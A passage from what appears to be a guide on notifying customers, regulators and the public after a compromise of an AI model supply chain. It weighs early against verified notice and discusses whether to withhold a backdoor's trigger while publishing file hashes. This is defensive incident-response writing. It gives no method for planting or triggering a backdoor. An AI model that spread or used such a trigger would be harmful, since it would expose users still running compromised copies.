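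All 50 states have their own breach laws, which generally apply when someone obtains personal data such as a name together with a Social Security number. A stolen access key would not normally count, but the records the attacker opened with it might. Some states require notice within a fixed number of days, while others require it without unreasonable delay, so a firm with customers across the country has to check where each affected person lives.

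### Early notice or verified notice

A firm that waits for verified facts avoids false alarms. An early notice can also be too narrow, as HiddenLayer's first post was, and readers it leaves out may think they are safe.

The trouble is that verification may never come. Suppose the example firm had said nothing to its customers for 48 hours while it waited for the scan on 12 April. If each customer stood to lose as much as the firm did, $250 an hour, the expected harm would have been:

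2 × $250 × 48 = $24,000

The scan was inconclusive, so the delay would have helped the customers very little. Calling them takes almost no effort and lets each customer choose between stopping the model and having a person check its work.

The European rules call for a short, early warning, with the details to follow. In its draft guidance, the Commission wanted manufacturers to assess a suspicious event immediately and update their reports as they learned more. Similarly, Hugging Face was still checking whether the attacker had reached customer data when it advised users in July to replace their tokens.

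**Firms should be quicker to call a product affected than to call it unaffected.** A customer wrongly told that a product is unaffected may keep running a compromised model and has no reason to check again, whereas a false alarm creates some extra work.

### Warning users without helping the attacker

A public warning also reaches the attacker, who may use the stolen keys at once or delete evidence. Publishing a backdoor's trigger would also let anyone use it against copies of the model that are still running.

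The Commission's draft guidance allows a manufacturer to limit technical details to the affected customers and publish more once it has dealt with the problem. This seems right for a trigger, but not for file hashes. Other users need the hashes to find the model, and an attacker can do little with them.

Reports to authorities could leak too. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), on the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that a central registry of exploited flaws, many of them without a fix, would be an extraordinary target. The worry is reasonable, but the first report, an early warning, needs few technical details, and the firm can reduce the risk further by leaving out the trigger. In exceptional cases, the response team that receives a report can also delay sharing it with other countries.

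The example firm would gain little from secrecy, because the security company has already published its findings, but a delay of a few hours is still useful. At noon, the firm asks its two customers to keep the news to themselves for the afternoon. It publishes its own statement after the administrator disables the last exposed credential at 14:20.

If the firm later finds the trigger, it should at first privately tell the hub, the security company and its two customers. It shouldn't keep the trigger from the public for long, because other people who built on B need it to test their own models.
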